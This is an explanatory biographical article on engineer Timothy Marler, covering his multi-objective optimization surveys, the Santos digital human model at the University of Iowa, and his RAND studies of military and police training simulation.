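# Timothy Marler: from digital human modeling at Iowa to defense technology research at RAND

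## Education and early research on optimization with conflicting goals

Timothy Marler is a mechanical engineer whose work has moved from the mathematics of design trade-offs to computer models of the human body, and then to studies of military technology at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization. RAND's *Timothy Marler* page lists publications from 2019 to 2026, including reports on training simulators, brain-computer interfaces and export controls on artificial intelligence. His career connects a widely used body of engineering theory with advice to the US military on new technology.

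Marler holds a B.S. from the University of Rochester, an M.S. from Penn State and a Ph.D. from the University of Iowa, all in mechanical engineering, according to The Org's *Timothy Marler*, an entry in an online directory of companies and their staff. The entry is this report's only source for his degrees. It also lists work at Amana Refrigeration, a maker of home appliances; HNI Corporation, which makes office furniture; and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. It has no dates, so it doesn't show which of these jobs came before the doctorate.

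A survey paper that Marler submitted in September 2002 lists the University of Iowa's Optimal Design Laboratory as the address. By March 2007, Marler was a senior research scientist at Virtual Soldier Research, the Iowa program behind the digital human model Santos, according to Radio Iowa's *U I program seeks to create virtual soldier* (2007). A bookseller's author note for Marler's 2009 book, *A Study of Multi-Objective Optimization Methods*, describes Marler as a licensed mechanical engineer.

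### Designs with more than one objective

An ordinary optimization problem has a single objective. For example, an engineer might look for the lightest bracket that will carry a given load without breaking. Weight is the objective, the bracket's dimensions are the design variables, and the limit on stress is a constraint. If the engineer also wants the bracket to bend as little as possible, the problem becomes one of multi-objective optimization. Making the bracket stiffer adds weight, so no choice of dimensions is best for both objectives.

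Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, write the general problem as follows:

Minimize F(x) = [F₁(x), F₂(x), …, Fₖ(x)], subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 and hₗ(x) = 0.

Here x is the list of design variables, each Fᵢ is an objective, and the g and h functions are the constraints. A quantity the engineer wants to maximize enters with a minus sign. The designs that meet every constraint make up the feasible design space. Each of these designs corresponds to a point in the criterion space, which has one axis per objective. Much of the theory concerns the shape of the feasible region in the criterion space.

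The usual definition of a good answer goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A feasible design x* is Pareto optimal if no other feasible design x has F(x) ≤ F(x*) in every objective and a strictly lower value in at least one. Nobody can improve such a design on one goal without making it worse on another. A design is weakly Pareto optimal if no other feasible design is better on all objectives at once. For example, if two brackets both have the lowest possible weight and one bends less, the one that bends more is still weakly Pareto optimal because no feasible bracket is lighter, even though the other is the better design.

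A problem may have infinitely many Pareto optimal designs. Mathematics alone can't rank them, so someone has to supply a preference to choose one.

### The 2004 survey

Jasbir Arora, Marler's co-author, worked in the same laboratory at Iowa. The survey condenses a longer technical report the two wrote in 2003. It covers problems with continuous design variables and functions that may be nonlinear. Marler and Arora sort the methods by whether the decision-maker states a preference before the search, after it, or never. They leave out interactive methods, in which the decision-maker keeps giving input while the algorithm runs.

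Most of the well-known techniques require the engineer to state preferences in advance. The engineer can attach a weight to each objective and minimize the total. In the lexicographic method, the engineer ranks the objectives, minimizes the first, then minimizes the second without worsening the first, and so on. In the ε-constraint method, the engineer minimizes the most important objective and sets limits on the others. Physical programming, which the engineer Achille Messac introduced in 1996, requires more detail. The user specifies which ranges of values are desirable, tolerable or undesirable for each objective, and the method builds a function from those ranges.

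If decision-makers cannot put their preferences into numbers beforehand, an algorithm can produce a spread of Pareto optimal designs for them to choose from afterwards. One such method, normal boundary intersection, finds the best design for each objective alone, spaces points evenly across the flat surface that joins those results in criterion space, and moves outward from each point until it meets the boundary of what is feasible. However, a graph can show two objectives clearly but three only with difficulty, and a long table of candidates is hard to choose from. Producing many designs also wastes computer time on those that are rejected.

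The remaining class of methods requires no stated preferences. These methods add up the objectives without weights, minimize whichever is largest, or use their product, an idea from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Marler and Arora call the resulting solutions arbitrary relative to the Pareto optimal set. They also point out that a preference still enters, because the exponent in a sum of powers determines how strongly the worst objective counts.

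Genetic algorithms have their own section. They keep a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a string, usually of binary digits. In every round, the algorithm selects the fitter designs, combines parts of paired strings to make new ones, and occasionally flips a digit at random. It needs no derivatives, so it can handle functions that are not smooth. With several objectives, "fitter" is hard to define. A common solution is to give rank one to every design that no other member of the population dominates, set those designs aside, give rank two to the undominated designs among the rest, and continue until every design has a rank. Other methods penalize designs in crowded regions to keep the population from converging on one part of the Pareto optimal set.

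Genetic algorithms are attractive because one run can approximate the whole Pareto optimal set. Marler and Arora observe, however, that Pareto optimality has no natural counterpart in the biological analogy, and a Pareto optimal design can appear in one generation and disappear by chance in the next. Many algorithms therefore store such designs separately, which requires repeated comparisons. According to the survey, as of 2004 nobody had compared the computational efficiency of genetic algorithms with that of gradient-based methods for approximating the set.

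Marler and Arora compare the methods mainly on two properties. The first is whether every answer a method returns is Pareto optimal. The second is whether the method can reach every Pareto optimal design if the user adjusts its settings. A method that lacks the second property may exclude the design the decision-maker would have liked best. Marler and Arora prefer methods with both properties, but they conclude that no single approach is superior. The choice depends on what information the problem provides, what the user prefers, what kind of solution is needed and what software is available.

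Marler and Arora also rate the methods from zero to five on several scales. For the capacity to use preference information, the weighted sum gets one, physical programming four, and the methods that postpone the choice five. Genetic algorithms get the maximum for programming difficulty. Marler and Arora say that these ratings are subjective, and they did not run all the methods on a common set of test problems, so the survey is better read as a summary of known properties than as a test of which method performs best. They also say that a low capacity for preferences is not always a fault, since a decision-maker may have few preferences to express.

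### What a weight expresses

The weighted sum is the most common method of all, and Marler and Arora came back to it six years later. Its formula is

U = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x),

and the method consists of minimizing U. If all the weights are positive, the result is always Pareto optimal. The reason is simple: a design that was better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a lower total, so the minimum could not have been where it was.

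With two objectives, all points in criterion space with the same total U lie on a straight line, and the ratio w₁/w₂ sets its slope. Minimizing U means sliding this line downward until it just touches the feasible region. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between the objectives. If w₁ is three times w₂, the method will accept up to three extra units of F₂ to reduce F₁ by one unit, and it will make the same trade whether F₁ is already excellent or very poor. People seldom have preferences of that kind. In the 2004 survey, Marler and Arora cite Messac's result that the weights would have to be functions of the objectives, not constants, for a weighted sum to mimic a decision-maker's preferences accurately.

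A weight on its own does not measure importance, because the exchange rate also depends on the units. If the bracket's mass is measured in grams instead of kilograms, F₁ becomes a thousand times larger. With the same weights, mass then counts a thousand times as much, although nobody's opinion of its importance has changed.

A machining problem in *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) has this difficulty in an extreme form. The aim is a smooth surface and a high rate of material removal. Among the Pareto optimal settings, roughness varies between about 0.5 and 0.8 micrometers, while the removal rate varies between about 2,800 and 35,000 cubic millimeters per minute. In a plain sum with equal weights, roughness would have practically no influence. The usual remedy is to normalize each objective:

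Fᵢ(norm) = (Fᵢ − Fᵢ(min)) / (Fᵢ(max) − Fᵢ(min)),

which puts every objective on a scale from roughly zero to one. Marler and Arora call this the most robust of the common transformations. It does not remove judgment, however. Dividing by the range has the same effect as changing the weight, and there is more than one way to choose the maximum. One can take the worst value an objective reaches at the designs that are best for the other objectives, or its absolute maximum, or an estimate based on engineering intuition. Two engineers who agree on the weights and disagree on the maximum may end up with different designs.

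In *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* (2005), Marler and Arora used simple example problems to examine how to transform and weight objective functions. They found that unrestricted weights work well for finding a single design that reflects preferences, whereas weights that sum to one are better for tracing the Pareto optimal set. Some transformations made the spread of designs worse, and a simple form of normalization had advantages.

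In the later paper, *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora (2010) note that many publications had applied the method but few had thoroughly discussed what its weights mean. They identify the factors that determine which design a given set of weights will produce, describe fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences beforehand, and offer guidelines for avoiding "blind use of the method".

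Work on these questions continues. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, prove that under mild assumptions a monotone transformation that preserves the set of efficient points (for practical purposes, the Pareto optimal ones) must act on each objective separately. Normalization is one such transformation, and it changes only which of the efficient designs a set of weights selects. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) argues that the only valid way to combine preferences across several criteria is a weighted average of z-scores, which measure each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations. This does not justify adding up raw objectives, because the average is taken over preference scores, which need not rise in step with kilograms or micrometers.

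### Where the weighted sum fails

Good scaling does not cure every problem. The following illustration is artificial. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and minimize both

F₁ = x and F₂ = 1 − x².

Raising x always makes F₁ worse and F₂ better, so every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Both objectives already range from 0 to 1, and units have no effect.

The weighted sum is w₁x + w₂(1 − x²). For any positive w₂, its graph bends downward like an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The sum is w₂ at x = 0 and w₁ at x = 1, so the method gives x = 0 when w₁ is larger and x = 1 when w₂ is larger. The two ends tie when the weights are equal, and no choice of weights gives a compromise such as x = 0.5.

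Minimizing the larger of the two objectives instead gives a compromise. As x increases, F₁ increases and F₂ decreases, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal. Setting x = 1 − x² gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Squaring the objectives before adding them also gives a compromise.

| What one minimizes | x | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w₁ larger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, w₂ larger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
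| F₁² + F₂² | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| The larger of F₁ and F₂ | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| The larger of 2F₁ and F₂ | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.828 |

The cause is the shape of the Pareto optimal set in criterion space. Here it bulges away from the origin, and a straight line sliding toward the origin touches it last at the corners. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) gives the general rule that a weighted sum can reach every point of a convex front with suitable weights, but may be unable to reach parts of a non-convex one. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since Marler and Arora report that non-convex Pareto optimal sets are relatively uncommon, though they cite several examples. The min-max approach also has drawbacks, since it may return a design that is only weakly Pareto optimal, and the standard way of solving it adds constraints.

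Another weakness is that evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced designs. In the machining study, even after normalization, every weight from 0 to 0.8 led to the same cutting speed, feed and depth, and the result changed only at 0.9. An engineer who tried a few weights in that range might have concluded that there was no trade-off.

### Applications and reach

Marler also applied these methods to engineering problems. The page *R. Timothy Marler* in the MaRDI portal, a German database of mathematical research, lists a paper on system identification for simplified crash models, which means fitting a simple model's parameters to crash behavior. The portal's page *Timothy Marler* lists a 2010 paper on how many cars a railway fleet should have.

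The survey was cited much more widely than either. The same database has an undated page for *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* that lists the first 100 works citing it and indicates there are more. At least two of the 100 are Marler's own, the rail-car paper and the 2010 paper on weights. The database undercounts citations because it draws on mathematical literature and preprints and so misses much of engineering, the survey's intended audience. Even so, the citing works include work on radiotherapy planning for prostate cancer, blood supply after natural disasters, the capacity of railway networks, university timetables and the location of courts in Portugal.

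## Modeling the human body at the University of Iowa

In Marler and Arora's work on design, the weights on the objectives represented an engineer's preferences. At Iowa's Virtual Soldier Research program, Marler and his colleagues applied the same mathematics to the human body. They assumed that people stand and move in ways that minimize quantities such as effort or discomfort. If that is right, a computer can solve an optimization problem to predict how a person will reach for a switch or lift a box.

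Karim Abdel-Malek, an Iowa professor with a background in robotics, founded the program in 2003. According to the University of Iowa's *History of Santos*, he was developing formulas for the motion of robot arms, and he and Arora showed that combining robotics and optimization could predict human motion too. TACOM, the US Army command for tanks and other vehicles, then gave them a contract to develop the idea, which led to the digital human model Santos.

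The simulated soldier was meant for testing equipment before anyone built it. Marler told Radio Iowa in 2007 that designers could save the cost of prototypes by seeing whether a virtual human could reach a pedal or lift an object. Testing some equipment on real soldiers was also dangerous. When the Army gave the program $1.6 million to help design body armor, Abdel-Malek said that using soldiers in the field as test subjects was clearly unacceptable, according to DefenceTalk's *Virtual Soldier Program Receives $1.6 Million To Help Army Design Armor* (2006).

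According to the same article, Marler was an adjunct assistant professor and senior research scientist, and one of six project leaders, including Abdel-Malek, on a team of 35. The publications also suggest a shared role. Marler is the first author of several papers on posture, but appears in the middle of long author lists on the main papers about motion. A patent application by Abdel-Malek, Arora and colleagues (2010), *System and methods for digital human model prediction and simulation*, lists Marler among its seven inventors.

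### Predicting a posture

A driver reaching for the radio can lean forward, stretch out an arm or twist at the waist, and many combinations of these movements will put a hand on the dial. A designer therefore can't predict the driver's posture from geometry alone. In *New Capabilities for the Virtual-Human Santos*, Yang, Marler and colleagues (2006) treat this prediction as an optimization problem in which the unknowns are the joint angles. The hand must come within a tiny distance of the target, and each joint angle must stay within its limits. Among the postures that meet these constraints, the software looks for the one that minimizes a measure of human performance, such as effort, discomfort or joint displacement (how far the joints have turned).

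The team added further requirements as constraints. One could keep Santos's elbows on the armrests of a seat. Another represented parts of the body as spheres and prevented them from overlapping, so that an arm couldn't pass through the chest. The team also added an objective for vision, because when the program minimized only discomfort, Santos touched the target without looking at it. A streamlined version of the program ran about 20 times a second, fast enough for a user to drag one part of the body across the screen while the rest followed realistically.

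Many other models use motion capture to record real people's movements, which the software then reproduces. Bataineh, Marler and colleagues (2015) object in *Neural Network for Dynamic Human Motion Prediction* that a recording can't change when the task does, and that such methods leave out the effects of loads and inertia. In the Radio Iowa interview, Marler drew a similar contrast with video games, whose characters look real but draw their reactions from a database.

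A made-up example with only two unknowns shows how the calculation works. A seated person has to move one hand forward by 60 cm, partly by leaning the torso (t centimeters) and partly by extending the arm (a centimeters). Effort rises with the square of each movement, and leaning costs four times as much as extending the arm by the same distance, because the torso is heavier. The problem is

Minimize 4t² + a², subject to t + a = 60.

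Replacing a with 60 − t leaves one unknown. The derivative of the total is then 10t − 120, which is zero at t = 12, so the person leans 12 cm and extends the arm 48 cm. At this point, leaning and extending the arm increase the total at the same rate, so trading one for the other would not lower it.

If a stiff sleeve stops the arm at 40 cm, the old solution exceeds that limit, and the best remaining one is t = 20 and a = 40. Total effort rises from 2,880 to 3,200, about 11 percent. This calculation doesn't require recording a person wearing the sleeve, and a designer comparing two kinds of armor could use both the new posture and the effort it takes. However, these results depend on the factor of four. If leaning took no more effort than reaching, the person without the sleeve would lean 30 cm and reach 30 cm.

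### What people minimize

Choosing the objective was therefore the hard part, and Marler did much of his own work on it. *A New Discomfort Function for Optimization-Based Posture Prediction* (Marler, Rahmatalla and colleagues, 2005) bases its measure of discomfort on three tendencies. People move body segments in sequence, drift toward a comfortable neutral position, and dislike holding a joint near its limit.

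Four years later, in *Use of multi-objective optimization for digital human posture prediction*, Marler, Arora and colleagues (2009) compared discomfort, joint displacement and a variation on potential energy as measures to minimize when predicting posture. Discomfort generally gave the most accurate postures. Potential energy did not govern posture to any significant degree, and they recommended using it only with other measures. They also combined the measures using a sum, a min-max method and a global criterion. The results were similar, with the sum slightly more realistic, so the method of combining measures mattered less here than the choice of measure.

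These early versions modeled the geometry of the body but not the forces on it, so a person would take the same posture whether holding a heavy tool or nothing. Other digital humans have had this weakness. Badola notes that in the well-known model Jack, the user applies a load after the software has found the posture, so the load does not affect it. In *Posture Prediction with External Loads* (2009), Liu, Marler and colleagues added joint torques to Santos's calculation and put different loads in each hand. The postures became more realistic, though this was only a pilot study.

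Because a predicted posture can look natural and still be wrong, *Validation Methodology Development for Predicted Posture*, by Marler, Yang and colleagues, accepts visual judgment only as a first indicator and calls for systematic comparison with measurements. The tests used reaches to points inside a vehicle. *Validation of predicted posture for the virtual human Santos*, by Yang, Rahmatalla and colleagues, lists these points as the top of the windshield pillar, the radio tuner, the glove box handle and the seatbelt adjuster.

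In *Multi-objective optimization-based method for kinematic posture prediction* (2011), Yang, Marler and Rahmatalla report results for twelve people in four groups by body size. Motion capture recorded the positions of the wrist, elbow and shoulder, and the angle of the elbow. The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect match, was above 0.70 both within and across the groups. This is fair evidence that the model predicts arm posture in a seated reach, but it doesn't establish how well the model predicts the posture of the spine, where many combinations of small bends can produce the same hand position.

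### From postures to motion

Motion is harder to predict than posture because forces and movements depend on each other. Engineers usually either compute the motion step by step through time from known forces or work backward from recorded motion to the forces. For a task that nobody has performed yet, they know neither the forces nor the motion.

Xiang, Chung and colleagues (2010), in *Predictive dynamics*, solve for both at once. Marler was the seventh of nine authors. The method works as follows:

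1. A smooth curve describes each joint angle over time. A few numbers, called control points, set the shape of the curve.
2. The curves give the speed and acceleration of every part of the body, and the equations of motion then give the torque that each joint must supply.
3. An optimization program adjusts the control points to reduce an objective such as total effort. The equations of motion act as constraints, along with the limits on strength and joint angles.

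The program therefore never has to integrate the equations of motion through time. Xiang and colleagues first tried the approach on a swinging pendulum, which has a known exact solution, and then on walking. In the Radio Iowa interview, Marler had said the walking model was based on the hypothesis that people try to minimize the torque on their joints.

*A Validation Protocol for Predictive Human Locomotion* (Rahmatalla, Xiang and colleagues, 2008), which Marler did not co-author, compared Santos's walk with that of four people. It found good qualitative agreement on six features of normal walking, such as knee bending and pelvic tilt.

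Predictive dynamics sometimes used recorded data. In the version that Bataineh and colleagues describe, the objective is to keep joint torques low and to keep the predicted motion close to a "seed" motion from motion capture. The seed supplies the general strategy, such as which foot goes first, and the physics adjusts the details. Using a seed makes the method more practical, but it also makes a good match with human movement weaker evidence that people minimize torque.

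### The lifting study

*Human lifting simulation using a multi-objective optimization approach* (2010), by Xiang, Arora and colleagues, is the clearest use of Marler's earlier subject, multi-objective optimization. Marler was the fourth of six authors. They simulated a man of average build lifting a 9 kg box from a height of about 37 cm to 137 cm in 1.2 seconds. The model had 55 degrees of freedom, including joint angles, each with five control points, for a total of 275 unknowns.

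The two objectives were effort and stability. Effort was the sum of all squared joint torques over the lift. Stability depended on the zero moment point, which is roughly the point on the ground where the forces on the body balance without tipping it over. A constraint kept this point within the area bounded by the feet, and the stability objective pulled it toward the middle of that area. Xiang and colleagues normalized both objectives by the method Marler and Arora had recommended and combined them in a weighted sum.

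They used the weights to find out what people minimize when they lift, rather than choosing the weights according to anyone's preferences. They varied the weight on effort from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the rest on stability, and compared the ankle, knee, hip, trunk, shoulder and elbow angles in each predicted lift with those in motion capture of real lifts.

The best match had a weight of 0.1 on effort and 0.9 on stability. Stability alone gave the worst match, a lift with a deeply bent back and almost straight knees. The error dropped as soon as effort had any weight, then stayed about the same for all the other combinations. Xiang and colleagues conclude that effort is the more important of the two and that stability would serve better as a constraint. The result also illustrates Marler and Arora's warning that a weight is not a direct measure of importance, so the best match doesn't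 mean that stability matters nine times as much as effort to a person lifting a box.

The measurements came from five healthy men with an average age of 34. Except at the shoulder, the predicted joint angles generally stayed within the 95 percent confidence band around the men's average and followed the same trends. Xiang and colleagues attribute the mismatch at the shoulder partly to the model's simplified version of that joint and partly to the difficulty of measuring it. They had not yet compared the predicted forces with measured ones, although an engineer would need the forces to judge the risk of injury.

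Another limitation is that the paper describes only one set of lifts, so the same men's movements appear to have been used both to choose the weights and to test the prediction. This probably did little harm, since only one number could vary and most of its values fit about equally well. A test on a different box or lift would still have been stronger evidence.

### Replacing the optimization with a neural network

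The lifting problem took 71 seconds to solve on a desktop computer. Other tasks took up to 40 minutes, and any change in load or body size meant solving the problem again. Mohammad Bataineh, a graduate researcher who worked with Marler, tried to avoid these repeated calculations by using artificial neural networks, which learn from examples how inputs relate to outputs. He planned to run the slow optimization in advance for a limited number of cases, train a network on the results, and use the network to estimate the rest.

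The group chose a general regression neural network, which is simple enough to write in one line:

predicted motion = (a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a_Q y_Q) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_Q).

Here y₁ to y_Q are the stored motions from the Q training cases. Each factor a is larger the more closely the new task resembles its training case. The prediction is therefore a weighted average of known motions, with most of the weight on the nearest ones. Training took only a few seconds because the network simply stores the examples. That suited a problem with few examples and hundreds of outputs. Each example needed a long computation, and someone had to inspect the result. For walking, the team produced 54 simulated motions and discarded two that looked odd.

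| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Training cases | Agreement with the original simulation (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a point | 3 | 41 | 31 | Joint angles above 0.97 |
| Walking with a backpack | 12 | 390 | 52 | Joint angles above 0.99; torques 0.96 and 0.88 |
| Jumping onto a box | 5 | 370 | 22 | Joint angles about 1 |

The touching task in *Artificial Neural Network-Based Prediction of Human Posture* (Bataineh, Marler and Abdel-Malek, 2013) shows why a high R² can mislead. The predicted joint angles were nearly right, yet in most tests the hand missed the target, because small errors add up along a chain of joints. An error of 0.03 radians at the shoulder, less than two degrees, moves the hand at the end of a 70 cm arm by about 2 cm. The original optimization avoided this by making contact with the target a constraint, which the network lacked. The network also had only 31 examples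 spread over the whole space in front of the body, so it had to average over distant cases, which made its predictions less accurate.

For walking and jumping, Bataineh and colleagues cut the computing time from between 1 and 40 minutes to a fraction of a second, and they reported "no noticeable reduction in accuracy". That claim holds for the joint angles but is too generous for the walking torques, where one of the two test cases reached only 0.88. They tested only two new cases per task and compared the network with predictive dynamics rather than with people, so any error in the original model would carry over to the network. They call for direct validation. In *Neural network for regression problems with reduced training sets* (2017), Bataineh and Marler returned to the shortage of training cases as a problem in its own right.

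### What Santos was used for

Caterpillar helped fund the 2006 work on posture and the lifting study, and the program's other sponsors included Deere, Ford and General Motors. The largest application the university describes was software for the US Marines to study the gear that troops carry. The program built it under a contract called "Lighten the Load", worth about $9 million according to the University of Iowa's *U.S. Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel to lead delegation* (2014).

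Kadrie (2014), in the student newspaper *The Daily Iowan*, describes the result, GruntSim. A user could set the body size of Santos or Sophia, the female model, add equipment with realistic mass, and watch the stresses on the body as the figure climbed a ladder. Three staff members were training 15 people to use the program at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. Abdel-Malek said that such virtual trials spared the Marines from calling in hundreds of people to test gear.

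This use went beyond the published tests described above, which covered twelve people reaching inside a vehicle, four walking and five lifting a moderate weight. Bataineh and colleagues state that the program checked each new simulated task against data from motion capture and force plates, which measure the force of the feet on the ground. Such checks can show that a motion is realistic, but not that the software can predict who will be injured. Predicting injury was still a research goal in 2016, when the Office of Naval Research gave the program $2.6 million to work on it. The University of Iowa's *Researchers awarded federal grant to create virtual tool for injury prevention* (2016) doesn't list Marler on that team.

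Marler had left the university by 2016, when a University of Iowa article described him as a former associate research scientist. The article listed him as chief research scientist at SantosHuman Inc., a company that offered virtual soldiers for testing clothing and equipment, and as a research scientist at RAND.

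## Military training and simulation research at RAND

Marler had joined RAND by 2016, but RAND's list of his publications starts in 2019. One of the listed projects ran a game in July 2018.

The US military pays for defense studies through RAND's federally funded research centers, such as the Arroyo Center for the Army and Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force and Space Force.

Author notes from 2020, August 2021 and May 2022 describe Marler as a senior research engineer at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, now listed on RAND's leadership page as the RAND School of Public Policy. It is unclear whether he still holds either post. RAND's list of his work runs to 2026, but The Org's undated entry lists him as co-founder and president of Virtual Systems Engineering, which develops virtual reality products, and includes RAND among the organizations he has worked for.

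### Live, virtual and constructive training

Most of the simulations Marler studied at RAND were meant to train the real people taking part in them, whereas his work at Iowa used a simulated person to test equipment.

*What Is JADC2, and How Does It Relate to Training?* (Marler, Sims and colleagues, 2022) defines three kinds of military simulation. In a live simulation, real people operate real weapon systems without a live enemy. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated systems, such as a flight simulator. In a constructive one, a computer program generates the people and their equipment. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) training can combine all three. For example, a pilot in a real jet might fly alongside a pilot in a distant simulator against enemy jets that exist only in software. Some people use the term LVC loosely, for any training with a simulated element.

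Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US military's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its services. A ship's radar might detect a missile, for instance, and software might then suggest which aircraft or ground battery should shoot it down. Air Force doctrine defines JADC2 more broadly, as the "art and science of decision-making to rapidly translate decisions into action".

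Marler and colleagues found no detailed definition of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) that everyone accepted. Some people used the term interchangeably with the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force program that is supposed to supply much of the technology. The paper describes JADC2 as an approach to making decisions and the Advanced Battle Management System as a system that makes the approach possible.

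The confusion matters because instructors can't design a course without knowing what its graduates will have to do. As of February 2021, the Air Force had set no requirements for training the new system's future users, or for the LVC equipment to train them on. Marler and colleagues wanted work on these requirements to start early. They cite a meta-analysis which found that new technology alone did not change organizations, and that successful innovation also required changes in structure and training. RAND's *Assessment of Joint All Domain Command and Control Requirements* (2023), which Marler and six others wrote for the Air Force, found that LVC training could help prepare the staff of air operations centers for JADC2.

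### How realistic a simulator must be

The first training study concerned how closely a simulator has to resemble real equipment. The Army trained platoons and companies partly in physical mock-ups of vehicles and helicopter cockpits. Its Training and Doctrine Command wanted to know what the Army would lose by using games on networked personal computers instead. Straus, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Simulation-Based Training in the U.S. Army*, reviewed earlier research, interviewed and surveyed people who build, run or use the simulators, and compared costs. Marler was the sixth of nine authors.

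The team distinguished physical fidelity, which is how closely a device looks, feels and responds like the real thing, from psychological fidelity, which is how far the training produces the same attention, workload and emotions as the real task. A cockpit with every switch in place has little psychological fidelity if the exercise gives the crew nothing difficult to decide. A laptop game can have a great deal if the players must watch one another's actions, help whoever is overloaded and time their moves together.

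Straus and colleagues concluded that psychological fidelity is the key to effective training, and that high physical fidelity does not necessarily improve learning or its transfer to the job. They thought this was especially likely to be true of the skills soldiers need to work as a unit, which are largely mental. Because mental skills fade faster than physical ones, soldiers need to practice them often, which is easier with cheap, accessible equipment.

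Users often saw it differently. Those who had trained in the helicopter simulator told the team that physical realism was important, but some also complained that the simulators lagged behind changes in the real aircraft. This problem recurs because every upgrade to the aircraft makes a physically realistic simulator out of date.

| Training system | Equipment | Yearly cost | Cost per soldier per day |
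|---|---|---|---|
| Close Combat Tactical Trainer | Mock-ups of ground vehicles | $65.4 million | $750 |
| Aviation Combined Arms Tactical Trainer | Mock-ups of helicopter cockpits | $52.3 million | $7,000 |
| Games for Training | Networked personal computers | $36.3 million | $200 |

The daily costs depend on how much soldiers use each system, so a helicopter trainer that often stands idle looks expensive even if it teaches well. Records of how much soldiers used the games were also inconsistent. A more serious gap is that the Army did not systematically collect data on what soldiers learned from any of these systems. At these daily costs, a day in the helicopter trainer would have to teach as much as 35 days of gaming to be equally cost-effective, but nobody had measured whether it taught more than a single day of gaming did.

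The recommendations are not quite consistent about this gap. Straus and colleagues said the move from mock-ups to games should depend on experiments comparing the two, but their first recommendation included beginning the move. The earlier research supports moving to games, but only such experiments could show whether a platoon that trains on laptops performs as well as one that trains in mock-ups.

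### A virtual domestic violence call

Marler was lead author of *Effective Game-Based Training for Police Officer Decision-Making* (Marler, Straus et al., 2020), which applies similar ideas to the police. It describes a virtual reality program for practicing decisions under stress. RAND worked on the program with the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies and the company Spaces. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, paid for part of the work.

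Many existing simulators train officers in the use of force, so the team focused on situations that call for talking. The researchers read studies of police stress and interviewed eleven first responders and police officers. They wrote scripts for five situations, including a roadside stop and a disturbance, and built a prototype for one of them, a domestic violence call.

The officer goes through a series of scenes, from planning the approach to deciding on an arrest. At each checkpoint, the program lists things the officer could say or do. A good choice earns a point for the skill being tested, such as communication, and a bad one loses a point. Running out of time also lowers the score. To add stress, the designers used dim light and the sounds of an argument. They also found that an imposing figure just outside the officer's field of view made an interview more stressful.

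This design ties each score to a skill that officers need, but picking a sentence from a list is easier than thinking of one while somebody is shouting. Marler and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested speech recognition and language processing as future improvements.

The team planned to test the prototype on about 30 Los Angeles officers in spring 2020, using questionnaires and wristbands that record signs of stress such as heart rate, but postponed the test because of social distancing. The test would mainly have shown whether officers felt immersed, became stressed and found the program useful. The team left the program's effect on officers' later police work for further research. The project's final report, *Improved Officer Decision-Making and Stress Management with Virtual Environments* (2024), still describes a pilot study that developed a framework.

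### Matching tools to skills

Even a good simulator is of limited use for joint training if it can't connect to the other services' simulators. Marler, Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness in *Supporting Joint Warfighter Readiness*, using documents, expert interviews and case studies. They found that the services had different processes for specifying and buying simulators, and that the disincentives to collaborate outweighed the incentives. They recommended that each service have one office to coordinate the work.

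The Air Force asked RAND what mix of live, virtual and constructive training is best for aircrews who need to stay ready for complex missions. In *A New Framework and Logic Model*, Marler, Straus and colleagues (2023) answered that no single mix is best. The Office of Training and Readiness at Air Force headquarters sponsored the work.

Air Force policy chose between live and virtual training according to the mission. Marler and colleagues thought this too coarse, because different missions can require the same skills and virtual tools differ greatly from one another. Their method has five steps:

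1. Choose missions that require difficult teamwork, such as defending against enemy aircraft.
2. Break each mission into tasks, and the tasks into skills, using lists the Air Force already has.
3. Have experts rate how crew members must interact to use each skill, including how many people take part and whether they rely on sight, sound or touch.
4. Have experts rate which interactions each training tool supports.
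5. Match the skills to the tools.

One of the skills is making real-time decisions about tactical priorities. An expert rated it as needing sight and sound, involving 6 to 15 people, and giving a moderate amount of built-in feedback. The expert also classed it as a skill for physically handling aircraft. The published rules then exclude two of the eight tools: holograms, which are reserved for planning and debriefing, and devices that simulate touch, because this skill doesn't depend on touch and involves too many people. The other six remain, from head-mounted displays to full-motion simulators. The method therefore only narrows the choice, and Marler and colleagues describe their software as a supplement to expert judgment.

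The final choice also depends on cost, safety, secrecy, available airspace and the crew's experience. For example, live flight might be the best way to teach a skill, but there may be no airspace for it. The team put these factors into a logic model, a diagram of how policies, goals and resources affect training and its results.

The report also returns to Marler's original subject. It suggests treating the mix as an optimization problem, in which the amounts and types of training are the variables, cost is a constraint and readiness is an objective. With invented numbers, a very simple version would be

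Maximize a√L + √V, subject to 10L + V = 110.

Here L is hours of live training, V is hours in a simulator, and a live hour costs ten times as much as a simulator hour. Because of the square roots, each extra hour teaches less than the one before. The factor a is how much more live training teaches. The best plan is 10 hours of each if a is 10, and about 8 live hours and 31 simulator hours if a is 5.

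The Air Force had no good way to estimate a figure like *a*, because it judged proficiency by the number and type of flights rather than by how well crews performed. Marler and colleagues therefore recommend better measures of performance and a continuing program of experiments. Without these, the match between skills and tools remains a hypothesis based on expert ratings.

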